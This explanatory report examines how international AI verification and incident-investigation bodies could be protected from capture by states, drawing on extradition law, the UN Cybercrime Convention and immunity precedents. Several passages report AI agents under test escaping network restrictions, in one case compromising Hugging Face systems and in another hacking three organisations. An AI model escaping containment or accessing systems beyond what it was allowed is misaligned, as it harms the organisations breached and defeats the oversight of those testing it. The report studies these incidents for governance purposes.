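# Institutional safeguards for international AI verification and incident-investigation bodies

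## What would an international AI verification or investigation body do, and who would want to bend it?

An international AI verification body would check whether states keep their agreements about artificial intelligence. An international incident-investigation body would establish what happened in a serious AI failure or misuse, and why. Neither existed in December 2026, although presidents, scientists and AI companies had been proposing them for much of that year. Their main argument was that a handful of companies in a few countries build the most capable systems, but an accident with one of those systems can do damage anywhere.

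A body of either kind would work on the territory of governments it might embarrass. Those governments could prosecute its inspectors, withhold its funding, or try to use its powers against people they dislike. International courts, arms inspectorates and police organisations have faced such interference for decades, and their experience is most of the evidence available to the designers of an AI body.

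### Two jobs

For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and watched every truck that left the gate. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 had banned a class of missiles, and the inspectors were there to confirm that no truck carried one. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

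Under an international AI agreement, states might agree to declare every training run above a certain amount of computing power. Inspectors could then count the chips in a data centre and compare the number with the owner's declaration, or compare the site's electricity use with the owner's account of what the machines had been doing. If the figures did not match, the inspectors would ask to come in and look further.

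Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Treaties between two states relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Treaties among many states used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, about ten times the bilateral rate. Two governments can inspect each other, but hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to organise. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) therefore sends out inspectors from The Hague, about a hundred international civil servants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out some 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Governments also find a neutral secretariat's conclusions harder to dismiss as politically motivated, and that credibility makes the institution worth capturing. There was little to gain from influencing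 the American inspectors at Votkinsk, because nobody thought they were neutral.

An incident-investigation body would start from an event such as the one in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI got past their network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It would have investigated how the agents got out, what they were trying to do, when staff noticed, and whether the same thing could happen at another laboratory. No such body existed, but METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, made its own inquiry. A UN panel of scientists later relied on that inquiry and on the two companies' disclosures for its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel's reason for doing such work internationally was that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise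 every new pattern.

Inspectors need access to places whose owners may have something to hide, and a rule to measure them against. Investigators can work even when no rule has been broken, but they depend on engineers to tell the truth about their own mistakes. Governments also have to decide when an incident deserves international attention. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that governments can set thresholds to identify the cases that need cross-border coordination. They add that the thresholds only work if it is clear what counts as an incident and who has which data at each stage. Otherwise, a government could keep a case below the threshold by withholding the data.

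### Bodies and proposals at the end of 2026

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI comes closest to being an international AI institution with its own scientific voice. The General Assembly established it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They write annual reports and shorter thematic briefs, which cover only non-military AI and are "non-prescriptive", meaning they set out evidence and options but do not tell governments what to do. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), UN officials support the work without directing it, and the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. These are reasonable protections for a body that reviews evidence and writes reports, but the panel does not carry out inspections, so no government has yet had to decide whether to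 give it access.

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by Stubb's office. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones of their day. Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing twenty states and the European Commission. The states included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories want companies to test models before release and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and they want governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

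That last request is modest. As the Hindustan Times points out, the Call is not binding, sets up no agency and leaves the thresholds undefined. It also does not specify who would appoint the institution's head, fund it or protect its staff. Stubb himself prefers a UN body like the IAEA, but he left the form open so as not to lose governments that are wary of the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026).

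The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were among those absent from the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Support then grew. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, counted thirty countries and the European Union by 6 November, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, put it at 32 states and the Commission later that month, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The United States had stated its opposition in February, when Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation to a summit in Delhi, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). Washington was more open to dealing with Beijing directly. The day before the Call, US and Chinese economic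 officials discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI with each other. If the two powers settle matters that way, they will probably do their own checking and feel little need for a secretariat, judging by past bilateral treaties.

About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a narrower request on 13 October in an open letter about models that can carry out cyberattacks. They propose an international body to oversee containment standards, the rules for keeping a model under test from reaching the outside world, and to keep a registry, eventually public, of significant security incidents. They also want developers to keep frontier models "air-gapped" at first, with no connection to external networks. The scientists argue that voluntary promises are not enough. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced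 AI* notes that, a month earlier, six large American technology companies had signed a White House accord with no formal means of enforcement.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the call for international oversight and regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the bloc's existing AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. The signatories concede part of LeCun's point. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them describing some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". This weakens the case for treating every incident as a sign of dangerous AI. It weakens the case for an investigation body much less, because somebody still has to find out whether bad engineering was the cause, and an independent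 finding would be more convincing than one from the company responsible.

In May 2026, OpenAI expressed support for a US-led global body, with China as a member, that would develop safety benchmarks and share information about risks, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a US-led forum of governments and independent experts. Chesterman and Hall (2026), who both served on an earlier UN advisory body on AI, note in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that Altman's article left out the UN. They propose instead that a coalition of willing states start an International Artificial Intelligence Agency without waiting for Washington and Beijing, so that neither could block the process.

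Two other proposals describe the mechanisms in more detail. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, has drafted an entire international agreement, with limits on AI development and arrangements for verifying them. The Future Society focuses more on incidents. In *International AI Governance*, it advocates common reporting formats, secure channels for sharing information, early warning and a coordinated response. Governments could build much of this network for detecting and containing incidents without giving anyone the right to inspect.

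By late November, diplomacy had produced more appeals than institutions. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral had signed a "Paris Call" from President Emmanuel Macron and promised shutdown mechanisms, while the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacked enforcement power. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risk "backed by independent and credible oversight" (quoted from Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). Gill had already explained that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing.

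### Capture, in both directions

A state captures a body when it gains enough control over the body's people, findings or powers to make them serve that state. A government can get much of what it wants from outside by penalizing honest work, so capture need not involve bribery or a loyal director.

One way to bend the body is to put pressure on it. A government can charge an inspector with a crime, withhold its budget contribution, push for a narrower mandate (the legal text that defines what the body may do, where and for how long), or keep a site closed. It usually stands to gain by preventing or delaying a finding, because a breach that nobody documents carries no penalty, and a critical report does far less harm if it arrives after the model is on sale. Prosecuting an inspector may also lead colleagues to ask fewer questions.

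Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release by arrangement with the companies that build them, has already faced a mild form of this pressure. The Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving the institute early access until 11 October 2026, CNA reported. The institute belongs to one government and has no treaty rights, so its case is a limited guide to what an international body would face. Still, it shows how a state that is home to the laboratories can deny an evaluator access without interfering with its staff or funding.

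Sometimes a state does not need to put pressure on an inspection body, because no other state dares to accuse it. Several arms-control treaties allow challenge inspections, in which one state requests a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments have tended not to request them when the suspect is backed by a great power. With AI, the suspect might well be the great power itself. They propose that unusual patterns in computing use should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would help, but somebody would still have to decide how unusual a pattern must be, and a government that fears inspection would want to influence who that is. Andersson Sundén and colleagues list calibrating the triggers among the work still to be done.

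A government may also want to use the body against others, in which case it wants the institution to be strong and on its side. An incident registry would hold details of security holes that their owners may not have closed. A verification body's files could show where a rival keeps its chips and what its best models can do. Some governments might value lists of people even more, which could include the engineer who reported an accident or an exile whom a prosecutor at home describes as a dangerous AI criminal. A notice from an international organisation can also get police to act in countries that would never act on the word of the government behind it. In all these cases, the government gains reach and the appearance of neutrality.

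Safeguards against outside pressure can conflict with safeguards against infiltration. Secrecy and legal protection for staff make it harder for an outside government to punish them, but also make it harder to notice that a member state has placed its own people inside and is reading the files. This worry is especially serious for OpenAI's proposal, because the United States would lead the body and is also home to the companies with the most to hide. The proposal's defenders could fairly answer that without American backing, the body might not get access to any sensitive information.

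Much of the pressure comes through ordinary criminal law, where three terms recur. Extradition is the surrender of a person by one state to another for trial or punishment. Mutual legal assistance is formal help between states in obtaining evidence for a criminal case. Immunity is protection from legal process, which for most international officials covers only what they do in their official capacity. All three usually serve honest purposes, and an inspector who takes bribes ought to face a court. But a politicised prosecution, meaning a criminal case whose main purpose is to punish, deter or discredit someone for political reasons, can look exactly like an honest one on paper.

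### How far the analogies reach

There are no international AI inspectors or registries yet, so the evidence on what would protect such a body comes from analogous institutions. Arms inspectorates are the best guide for gaining access to secret sites, and air-accident investigators are the best guide for getting candid testimony. International courts have the most experience of states that go after officials, and INTERPOL, the police cooperation organisation, has the most experience of states that use its notices to go after their opponents. AI differs from what these bodies deal with in ways that should lower confidence that their lessons apply directly.

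Very few states and firms hold the evidence. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%, according to the UN panel's preliminary report, as cited in The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. An AI inspectorate that lost access to the United States would lose most of what it was set up to inspect, whereas a nuclear inspectorate that lost access to one country would still have most of its work to do. This concentration is also the main difficulty with Chesterman and Hall's plan to begin without the United States and China. A coalition could develop methods, train staff and earn some trust, but its inspectors would have no access to about nine-tenths of that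 computing power.

The evidence is also secret and worth a lot of money. An arms inspector can look inside a truck without learning how to build a missile, but an evaluator may need a frontier model's weights to examine it properly. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that make the model work, and anyone who copies them has the model. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to refuse access, and a government can give the same reason to hide a less legitimate motive.

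Andersson Sundén and colleagues add further differences. Sarin has no civilian use, so finding it is enough to show a violation, whereas the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and an accused state could dismiss that judgement as political more easily than it could a chemical sample. AI expertise is also expensive. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier laboratory may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. A body that cannot match those salaries may end up borrowing experts on secondment from governments that remain their employers, and the experts will know that those governments decide on their next job. The inspection rules for chemical weapons have largely held since 1997, but AI capabilities change every six to 24 months,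 so inspectors would constantly need new rules, and each revision would give an unhappy member a chance to bargain down the body's powers.

The difference with the least precedent is that testing an AI system can look like a crime. To find out whether a model can break into computers, an evaluator tells it to try inside a sealed environment, but models sometimes get out. After OpenAI's models escaped, Anthropic searched its own records and found that several of its Claude models had reached the internet from such environments and hacked into three organisations, as early as April 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. If that happened during an international inspection, the inspector would have caused a real intrusion into a company's systems, and unauthorised access to computers is an offence in many countries. A prosecutor who wanted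 to charge a nuclear inspector would usually have to invent a case, whereas the logs of an AI inspector's routine tests might be enough to support one.

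## How do extradition and legal assistance work, and where can they be misused?

A prosecutor has no powers outside her own country, so she has to ask another state to hand over a suspect, through extradition, or evidence, through mutual legal assistance. Both procedures contain safeguards against politicised prosecution, but most of them depend on someone in the requested state noticing the political motive and being willing to offend the requesting government.

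### Charges an investigator could face

For an AI investigator, the most likely charge is unauthorised access to a computer. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, adopted in December 2024 but not yet in force, contains a common definition of this offence. Article 7, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires members to make it a crime to intentionally access "the whole or any part of" a computer system "without right". A prosecutor does not have to show that the investigator meant to steal or damage anything, unless the country has used an option in the same article to narrow the offence.

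Azerbaijan has used that option. Its declaration, reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, limits liability to people who get past security measures "with the purpose of obtaining electronic data, or other dishonest or criminal intent". This narrower wording would still give an AI investigator little protection, because her purpose would be to obtain data.

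Her best defence is that she did not act "without right" if she had permission. But the server's owner, the model's developer and the country's government may each claim the authority to give that permission. Permission to access one machine also does not cover others that an escaped model might reach. She could argue that she never intended the model to reach them, but the prosecutor could respond that she told it to break into systems. The convention does not settle these arguments, because it leaves defences to national law.

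Investigators could face other charges even if every test goes as planned. Copying model weights or internal logs can look like theft of trade secrets. If a government has classified the location of a military data centre, stating that location in an inspection report can disclose a state secret. Sending the report to headquarters can look like espionage, since headquarters is in a foreign country for almost everyone the body inspects. Weights and technical data may also be subject to export controls, which an investigator could breach by carrying them across a border on a laptop or, in some countries, by showing them to a foreign colleague.

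### How extradition works

The prosecutor's choice of charge affects which safeguards apply later. Many extradition treaties have a political-offence exception, which lets a state refuse to surrender people for crimes against the state itself, such as treason or espionage. The exception depends mostly on the nature of the crime, so it does little against an ordinary charge brought for a political reason. A government that wants an investigator extradited therefore has a reason to charge her with hacking rather than espionage.

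The government then sends a request describing the alleged conduct. The request needs a legal basis, usually a treaty. Old treaties list the crimes they cover, and defence lawyers look for gaps in the list. In Ghana, lawyers for Frederick Kumi, whom the United States wants on fraud-related charges, argued that a 1931 treaty does not mention wire fraud or money laundering, Modern Ghana reported.

The requested state usually also checks for dual criminality, the rule that the conduct must be a crime in both countries. This protects well against a charge such as insulting the president, which many countries do not recognise, but poorly against a charge of hacking, which most countries do. The rule is less predictable when the conduct took place outside the requesting country. Solicitors Journal's *Modernising cross-border criminal justice*, an article on a June 2025 review by a British law-reform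 network, notes that the recent El-Khouri case significantly changed how British courts assess such conduct. AI investigators would often be in this position, because their own governments might charge them for work they did elsewhere.

Police can make a provisional arrest before the full extradition request arrives if the requesting state persuades them that the matter is urgent. States often ask for such arrests through INTERPOL's channels, including its Red Notices. As a safeguard, the requesting state must send the complete papers by a deadline, typically within some weeks. But by then the suspect has already been detained, and no court has examined the motive for the charge. The arrest alone may therefore be enough for a government that mainly wants to interrupt an inspection.

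The next step is a court hearing rather than a trial. According to a July 2026 Associated Press report on British requests to the United States, carried by WTOP, a federal judge checks whether the alleged conduct would be a crime in America and whether there was a "reasonable basis" for the charges. Jacques Semmelman, a New York lawyer who specialises in extradition, said that "the government holds all the cards" because the rules of evidence let it submit whatever it likes. Suspects do sometimes win. In 2015 an American judge refused a request because there was too little evidence that an art dealer knew an inherited painting had been stolen from a Polish museum. An investigator whose own logs record the test would find it harder to argue that the evidence was insufficient.

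Courts in many countries can also refuse extradition if the purpose of the request is persecution, or if the suspect would face torture or a grossly unfair trial. That purpose is hard to prove because most of the evidence is in the requesting government's files. The human-rights bars work best against states with notorious prisons or courts. They are much less useful when a state with respectable courts brings a bad case, and a state with a large AI industry might well have such courts.

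A government can also try an absent suspect and then request her return to serve the sentence. Many states refuse to surrender someone after a trial in absentia unless she can have a new one. The requesting government can promise a retrial, decent prison conditions, or no death penalty. Lawyers call these promises diplomatic assurances. According to Solicitors Journal, the British review found that reliance on them was growing, that the criteria for accepting them were unclear, and that oversight and remedies for breaches were lacking.

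The final decision on extradition usually belongs to a minister, or in the United States to the secretary of state. Semmelman said that the secretary approves it in most cases. This political discretion can protect a person when the courts cannot, but it tends to help people who matter to the government using it. In 2020 the Trump administration declined to extradite Anne Sacoolas, the wife of an American intelligence officer, who had fatally struck a young man while driving in England.

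Ministers also bargain over extradition. At a UN and INTERPOL fraud summit, Ghana's deputy attorney general, Justice Srem Sai, rejected any arrangement that sent cybercrime suspects to the West without a quicker way to get political corruption suspects back. Ghana was then seeking its former finance minister from the United States while processing the American request for Kumi. Modern Ghana did not report a swap, and Sai's demand for reciprocity is reasonable. But if two states did trade suspects, an international investigator without a powerful government's backing would be in a weak position.

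The rule of speciality is meant to protect people after surrender by allowing the requesting state to try them only for the offences named in its request. Without it, a state could request someone on a hacking charge and then prosecute her for espionage. But after handing her over, the requested state can do little about a breach except protest and be more careful with future requests. The British review also found that the procedures for speciality were inconsistent and offered too few effective appeals.

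### Evidence has fewer protections

A request for mutual legal assistance normally goes from one government's central authority to another's. It summarises the facts and sets out what evidence is wanted and why. If the receiving authority accepts the request, police or a court collect the evidence under their own law and send it to the requesting state. A search may require a warrant, but there is usually no arrested person with a lawyer, no surrender hearing and no final decision by a minister. Under Article 40 of the cybercrime convention, the requesting state may ask for the request to stay confidential, so an investigator might never learn that a foreign prosecutor has read her email.

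Dual criminality is also a weaker safeguard for legal assistance than for extradition. Under Article 40 of the UN Cybercrime Convention, a state may decline assistance if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, but it may also choose to help. For extradition, the convention normally requires dual criminality, although states whose law permits it may waive the requirement. Global Network Initiative's *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention* therefore goes too far in criticising the treaty for an absence of dual-criminality provisions.

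The criticism is nearly right about data preservation. One state can ask another to order a company to keep specified data for at least 60 days, and to hide this from the user, while the requesting state prepares a full request. Article 42 expressly removes dual criminality as a condition. A state that normally insists on dual criminality can reserve the right to refuse, but only for crimes outside the convention's list, so the reservation would not cover illegal access. Preservation does not give the requesting state the data, but it keeps an investigator's messages from being deleted before the full request arrives.

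The requested state can refuse assistance if providing it would harm the state's sovereignty, security or other essential interests. It can also refuse if it has substantial grounds for believing that the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, religion, nationality or a few similar reasons. In practice, an official has to judge this from a summary that the requesting government wrote. If the request seems plausible, such as one about a hacked server, a busy official may see no reason to look further.

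The convention has an equivalent of speciality for evidence. A government may not use the material for a case other than the one it described in its request, unless the supplying state agrees or the material helps a defendant. This may keep a document out of court, but officials will still know the names of the engineers who spoke to an investigator. A government that wants to punish those engineers could arrange for them to lose their jobs or security clearances without going to court.

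States can also exchange information without a formal request, and police forces can deal with each other directly. These routes are useful in an emergency, but they involve fewer checks on the purpose of the exchange. Britain has never comprehensively reviewed its mutual legal assistance system, according to Solicitors Journal, even though a growing number of cases need evidence from abroad.

There is a strong case for making evidence easy to move across borders. In its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the European Commission argued for signing the convention, citing its own 2018 finding that at least 85% of criminal investigations needed electronic evidence and at least 55% involved a cross-border request for evidence. If every request needed something like an extradition hearing, many ordinary fraud cases would stop. An AI body therefore cannot expect states to give up fast legal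 assistance, and would do better to negotiate specific protection for its own files and witnesses.

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Russia proposed the UN convention, as Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* recounts. It had refused to join the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention, which now has 82 parties, including the United States. The final UN treaty is much narrower than Russia wanted. It covers illegal access, interception, interference with data and systems, online fraud, child sexual abuse material and a few other offences, but not the political crimes Russia had asked for.

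Its extradition article applies only to offences that the convention creates. These include illegal access but not espionage or breaches of export controls. Members must treat these offences as included in every extradition treaty they have with each other, which fills the kind of gap that Kumi's lawyers relied on. Members without a treaty may use the convention instead. Azerbaijan has declared that it will, and Vietnam will do so with states that do the same. The article has no speciality rule, so a suspect has to rely on the law of the requested state or on another treaty for that protection.

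The evidence provisions are much broader and cover any "serious crime", which the convention defines as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Trade-secret theft, disclosure of state secrets and export-control offences would all qualify wherever the national penalty is high enough. A government could therefore use the convention to seek evidence against an investigator even if the charge did not allow it to seek her extradition under the convention.

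The Commission believes the treaty's four-year threshold is a protection because it restricts cooperation to grave cases and helps keep it proportionate. In Human Rights Watch's *Joint Statement on the Signing of the UN Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), nineteen organisations reply that many governments impose sentences of this length for criticising them, for investigative journalism and for whistleblowing. The critics have the better argument on this point, because each state sets its own penalties and can bring a new offence within the treaty by raising the maximum sentence.

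Security researchers raised objections that apply closely to AI testing. In February 2024 the digital-rights group EFF submitted a letter on behalf of 124 signatories, who warned that the draft could expose good-faith researchers to prosecution in several countries at once. They wanted the illegal-access offence to require malicious intent, and they considered "without right" too vague. They also objected to letting authorities compel people who understand a computer system to help search it, because they feared that police could force individual employees to defeat their own company's security.

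The final text left the most important of these points open. It still makes malicious intent optional, retains the phrase "without right", and allows states to compel help within what is "reasonable". The treaty does exempt people who possess hacking tools for authorised testing, and it invites states to recognise the contributions of security researchers, within the limits of national law. A critique in CyberScoop argues that this recognition falls far short of legal protection, and it would be a weak defence in court. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on the UNCC ahead of the Signing Ceremony* (2025) warned more broadly that the convention could permit the harassment of technology company employees, whose testimony an incident investigation would depend on.

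Supporters point out that the convention forbids members to interpret it as permitting the suppression of human rights. The Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Joint Statement on the Adoption of the UN Convention Against Cybercrime* (2025) describes the safeguards as binding, and its member governments promise to demand accountability from states that use the treaty against company employees or good-faith researchers. The Commission calls the grounds for refusing cooperation "unprecedented". This overstates their novelty, since the Budapest Convention already lets a state withhold data on grounds of political persecution, as Meduza notes.

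When Britain signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime, its representative said that it would not cooperate with any state that failed to comply with the required safeguards (Whittaker, 2025, *UK national statement on signing the UN Convention against Cybercrime*). If Britain keeps to this, the policy will protect people and data in Britain, but not an investigator arrested in another country. The underlying weakness, according to Human Rights Watch and its co-signatories, is that members have no mechanism for suspending a state that systematically abuses the treaty. Each government therefore has to recognise and refuse bad requests by itself.

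No one can yet test these predictions, because the convention is not in force. By 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed and three had ratified, according to Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. The three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. The convention takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification. China, Russia, Britain, France and the EU signed at the opening ceremony in October 2025, and the Dutch Treaty Database records later signatures by Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, Norway and India. The United States has not signed. At the time of the ceremony, the State Department told The Record that it "continues to review the treaty". Unless the United States joins, prosecutors cannot use the convention to get people or evidence from the country with most of the world's AI computing power.

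Some governments already want to add crimes to the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes proposals for a protocol that states will discuss in January 2027. China wants to criminalise deliberately spreading false information with AI. Russia's draft includes extremism, the criminal use of AI, and a catch-all for other intentional unlawful acts that cause substantial harm through computer systems. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint, arguing in various ways that states should first show a gap in existing law.

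A broad AI offence would be a particular problem for investigators, who could be charged with spreading falsehoods for publishing an unwelcome incident report. Dual criminality would offer little protection between states that accepted the offence, because each would have to make the same conduct a crime. Such an offence is still some way off, because the protocol is only a proposal and many of the convention's signatories oppose its broadest parts.

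### One investigator and four states

Suppose the convention is in force and States A, B, C and D have joined it. An investigator is a citizen of State A but works for a body based in State B. After an incident involving an AI company from State A, she tests the company's model on a server in State C. State C's government and the server's operator have given permission, but the company has not. State A charges her with illegal access. When she changes planes in State D, State A asks State D to arrest her. Assume no immunity applies.

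A can bring the charge even though she did nothing on its territory, because the convention allows states to claim jurisdiction over offences committed abroad by or against their citizens. C has the closer connection to the events, but it does not consider them a crime and has no case of its own.

The provisional arrest would probably succeed. D must be satisfied that the circumstances are urgent and justify an arrest, and the case would look urgent because her connecting flight leaves in two hours. D's police would have a short description of a hacked server and a named suspect, just as they would in an honest case. Foreign prisoners normally ask their own consulate for help, but her consulate represents the government that wants to imprison her.

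Her lawyer would then turn to dual criminality. D has an illegal-access offence, because the convention requires one. If D has limited it to people who act dishonestly, she has a good argument. She has another if D's law would not apply to a D citizen who did the same thing abroad. Otherwise, much depends on whether the permission she had in C gave her a "right" to enter the system. A letter from C's government would be her best evidence, but the court in D might decide that her trial in A should settle what the permission meant.

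The political-offence exception is unlikely to help, since A chose to charge her with an ordinary computer crime. Refusal for persecution is also uncertain, because the listed grounds are sex, race, language, religion, nationality, ethnic origin and political opinions, and A is pursuing her because of her work. Her lawyer could argue that A treats an honest report as a hostile political opinion, and point to the timing of the charge or to angry statements by A's ministers. The court might accept this, but the treaty would then only release D from the duty to extradite. Whether D must refuse depends on its own law and its other human-rights obligations.

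If A has decent prisons and generally fair courts, the human-rights bars to extradition will not stop her surrender either. A may also assure D that it will try her only for illegal access. Suppose D accepts the assurance and surrenders her, and A then charges her with espionage. If D's law or a treaty with A includes the speciality rule, that rule forbids the new charge, but D would have to enforce it from abroad against a government that has already broken its word.

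D's minister can still release the investigator after the court has approved extradition. B, C and the body would presumably ask for this. A might offer trade concessions or threaten to ignore D's own extradition requests. The outcome would then depend on how much D valued the AI agreement compared with its relations with A, not on the law.

A might be able to get her data without winning the extradition case. While she is in custody, A can ask D to preserve the data on her laptop, without showing dual criminality, and then request a search and a copy. D may refuse if it thinks the request would harm its essential interests or if it suspects persecution, but the convention does not list the confidentiality of an international investigation as a ground for refusal. D could release her and still give A her interview notes, including the names of company engineers who had talked to her in confidence.

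Her release in D would not bind any other country either. A could request her extradition from the next state on her route, or convict her in absentia and request her return to serve the sentence. Each new court might also refuse, but she would risk arrest every time she travelled. If that risk stopped her from travelling, she could not inspect sites abroad, and A would have removed her from the case without extraditing her.

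The body could reduce some of these risks by obtaining written permission from everyone with a plausible claim over the server and the model, keeping sensitive files off the laptops its staff travel with, and checking where their flights connect. The states setting up the body could do more by agreeing in its founding treaty to refuse any request for a person or evidence that is based on authorised work for the body. That would deal with the gap in the list of persecution grounds, but only in countries that had joined the treaty. If D had not joined, she would still have to rely on its courts and its minister.

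## How far does legal immunity protect inspectors and their files?

Immunity would affect the investigator's case in State D before any argument about extradition law. A court that accepts her claim of immunity does not decide whether she broke into the server, because it cannot try her for acts that were part of her work for an international organisation. Governments have granted such immunities widely since the 1940s, and police and prosecutors mostly respect them. Disputes are usually about whether a particular act was official, who decides that, and whether the police wait for the decision.

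### What the treaties grant

The main model for inspectors' immunity is the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (1946), which more than 160 states have joined. Under it, UN officials are immune from legal process for what they say, write and do "in their official capacity". This functional immunity covers an inspection report but not a car crash on a weekend trip. The Secretary-General and the assistant secretaries-general also have the immunities of diplomatic envoys, which protect the person almost regardless of the act. If an ambassador causes a crash, the host country can expel her, but its police may not arrest her.

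The difference between functional and diplomatic-style immunity matters most in the first hours after an arrest. Functional immunity depends on facts such as whether a test was part of the investigator's job, and a government can detain her while it disputes them. With diplomatic-style immunity, the police only need to know who she is to establish that she is immune. Governments grant it sparingly because it also shields people who commit ordinary crimes.

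The 1946 Convention has separate rules for "experts on mission", who carry out a task for the UN but are not its staff. They have functional immunity, and during the mission and related travel, nobody may arrest or detain them or seize their baggage. The convention does not expressly give ordinary UN officials this protection from arrest. The 40 scientists on the UN's AI panel would probably count as experts on mission.

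The IAEA's *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1962) gives staff inspectors the same protection from arrest as experts while they are inspecting or travelling to or from an inspection. The protection applies only "so far as is necessary" for their work, so a state could argue that a few hours of questioning did not interfere with it. A state that suspects an inspector of abusing an immunity must first consult the agency. If they cannot agree, the question goes to the International Court of Justice. Even if the state wins, it may not withhold immunities in a way that stops the agency from doing its main job.

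The Chemical Weapons Convention offers more protection. Its verification annex gives working inspectors a diplomat's freedom from arrest and immunity from criminal jurisdiction for their whole stay in the inspected country. Their papers, samples and approved equipment are inviolable, so the authorities may not search or seize them. Inspectors are also protected when they pass through other member states, and after they leave they remain immune for their official acts. This is the best precedent for an AI body, because governments accepted it for inspectors in chemical plants full of trade secrets. In return, a state can reject individual inspectors in advance, but not once it has received notice of a particular inspection.

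A headquarters agreement adds protection in the host state, where most of the staff live and the body probably keeps its servers, but it binds only that state. Under the UN's 1947 agreement with the United States, American officials need the Secretary-General's consent to enter the headquarters district on official business, and they may not obstruct UN staff on their way there. For many other organisations, immunity in the United States rests on a 1945 statute that lets the president withdraw it by executive order. An AI body that expected to inspect American data centres would need immunity that is harder to withdraw.

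All these immunities belong to the organisation. Its head can waive them, and has a duty to do so if they would obstruct justice and waiving them would not harm the organisation's interests.

### The two advisory opinions

When the UN and a member state disagree about the 1946 Convention, the UN can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. Such opinions are not normally binding, but under this convention both sides must accept them as "decisive". The court has given two major opinions on experts, both involving experts who faced trouble in their own countries.

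In 1985 a UN human-rights sub-commission asked Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian jurist, to write a report on human rights and young people. He did not appear at the 1987 session where he was due to present it. Romania told the UN that he had had a heart attack. Mazilu wrote that the authorities had forced him to retire and refused to let him travel, and that he was under police surveillance. In 1989 the UN's Economic and Social Council asked the court whether the convention's rules on experts applied to him. Romania argued that the rules did not protect an expert in the country where he lived.

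The court disagreed unanimously. Mazilu had a mission and was protected for as long as it lasted, whether or not he travelled and even though his term on the sub-commission had ended. The protection also applied against his own government, unless that government had made a valid reservation (a formal statement that it does not accept part of a treaty). The convention's wording supports this reading, because it denies delegates immunity against the member state they represent but makes no such exception for officials or experts. Romania's government fell a week after the court gave its opinion on 15 December 1989, so the case does not show whether that government would have complied.

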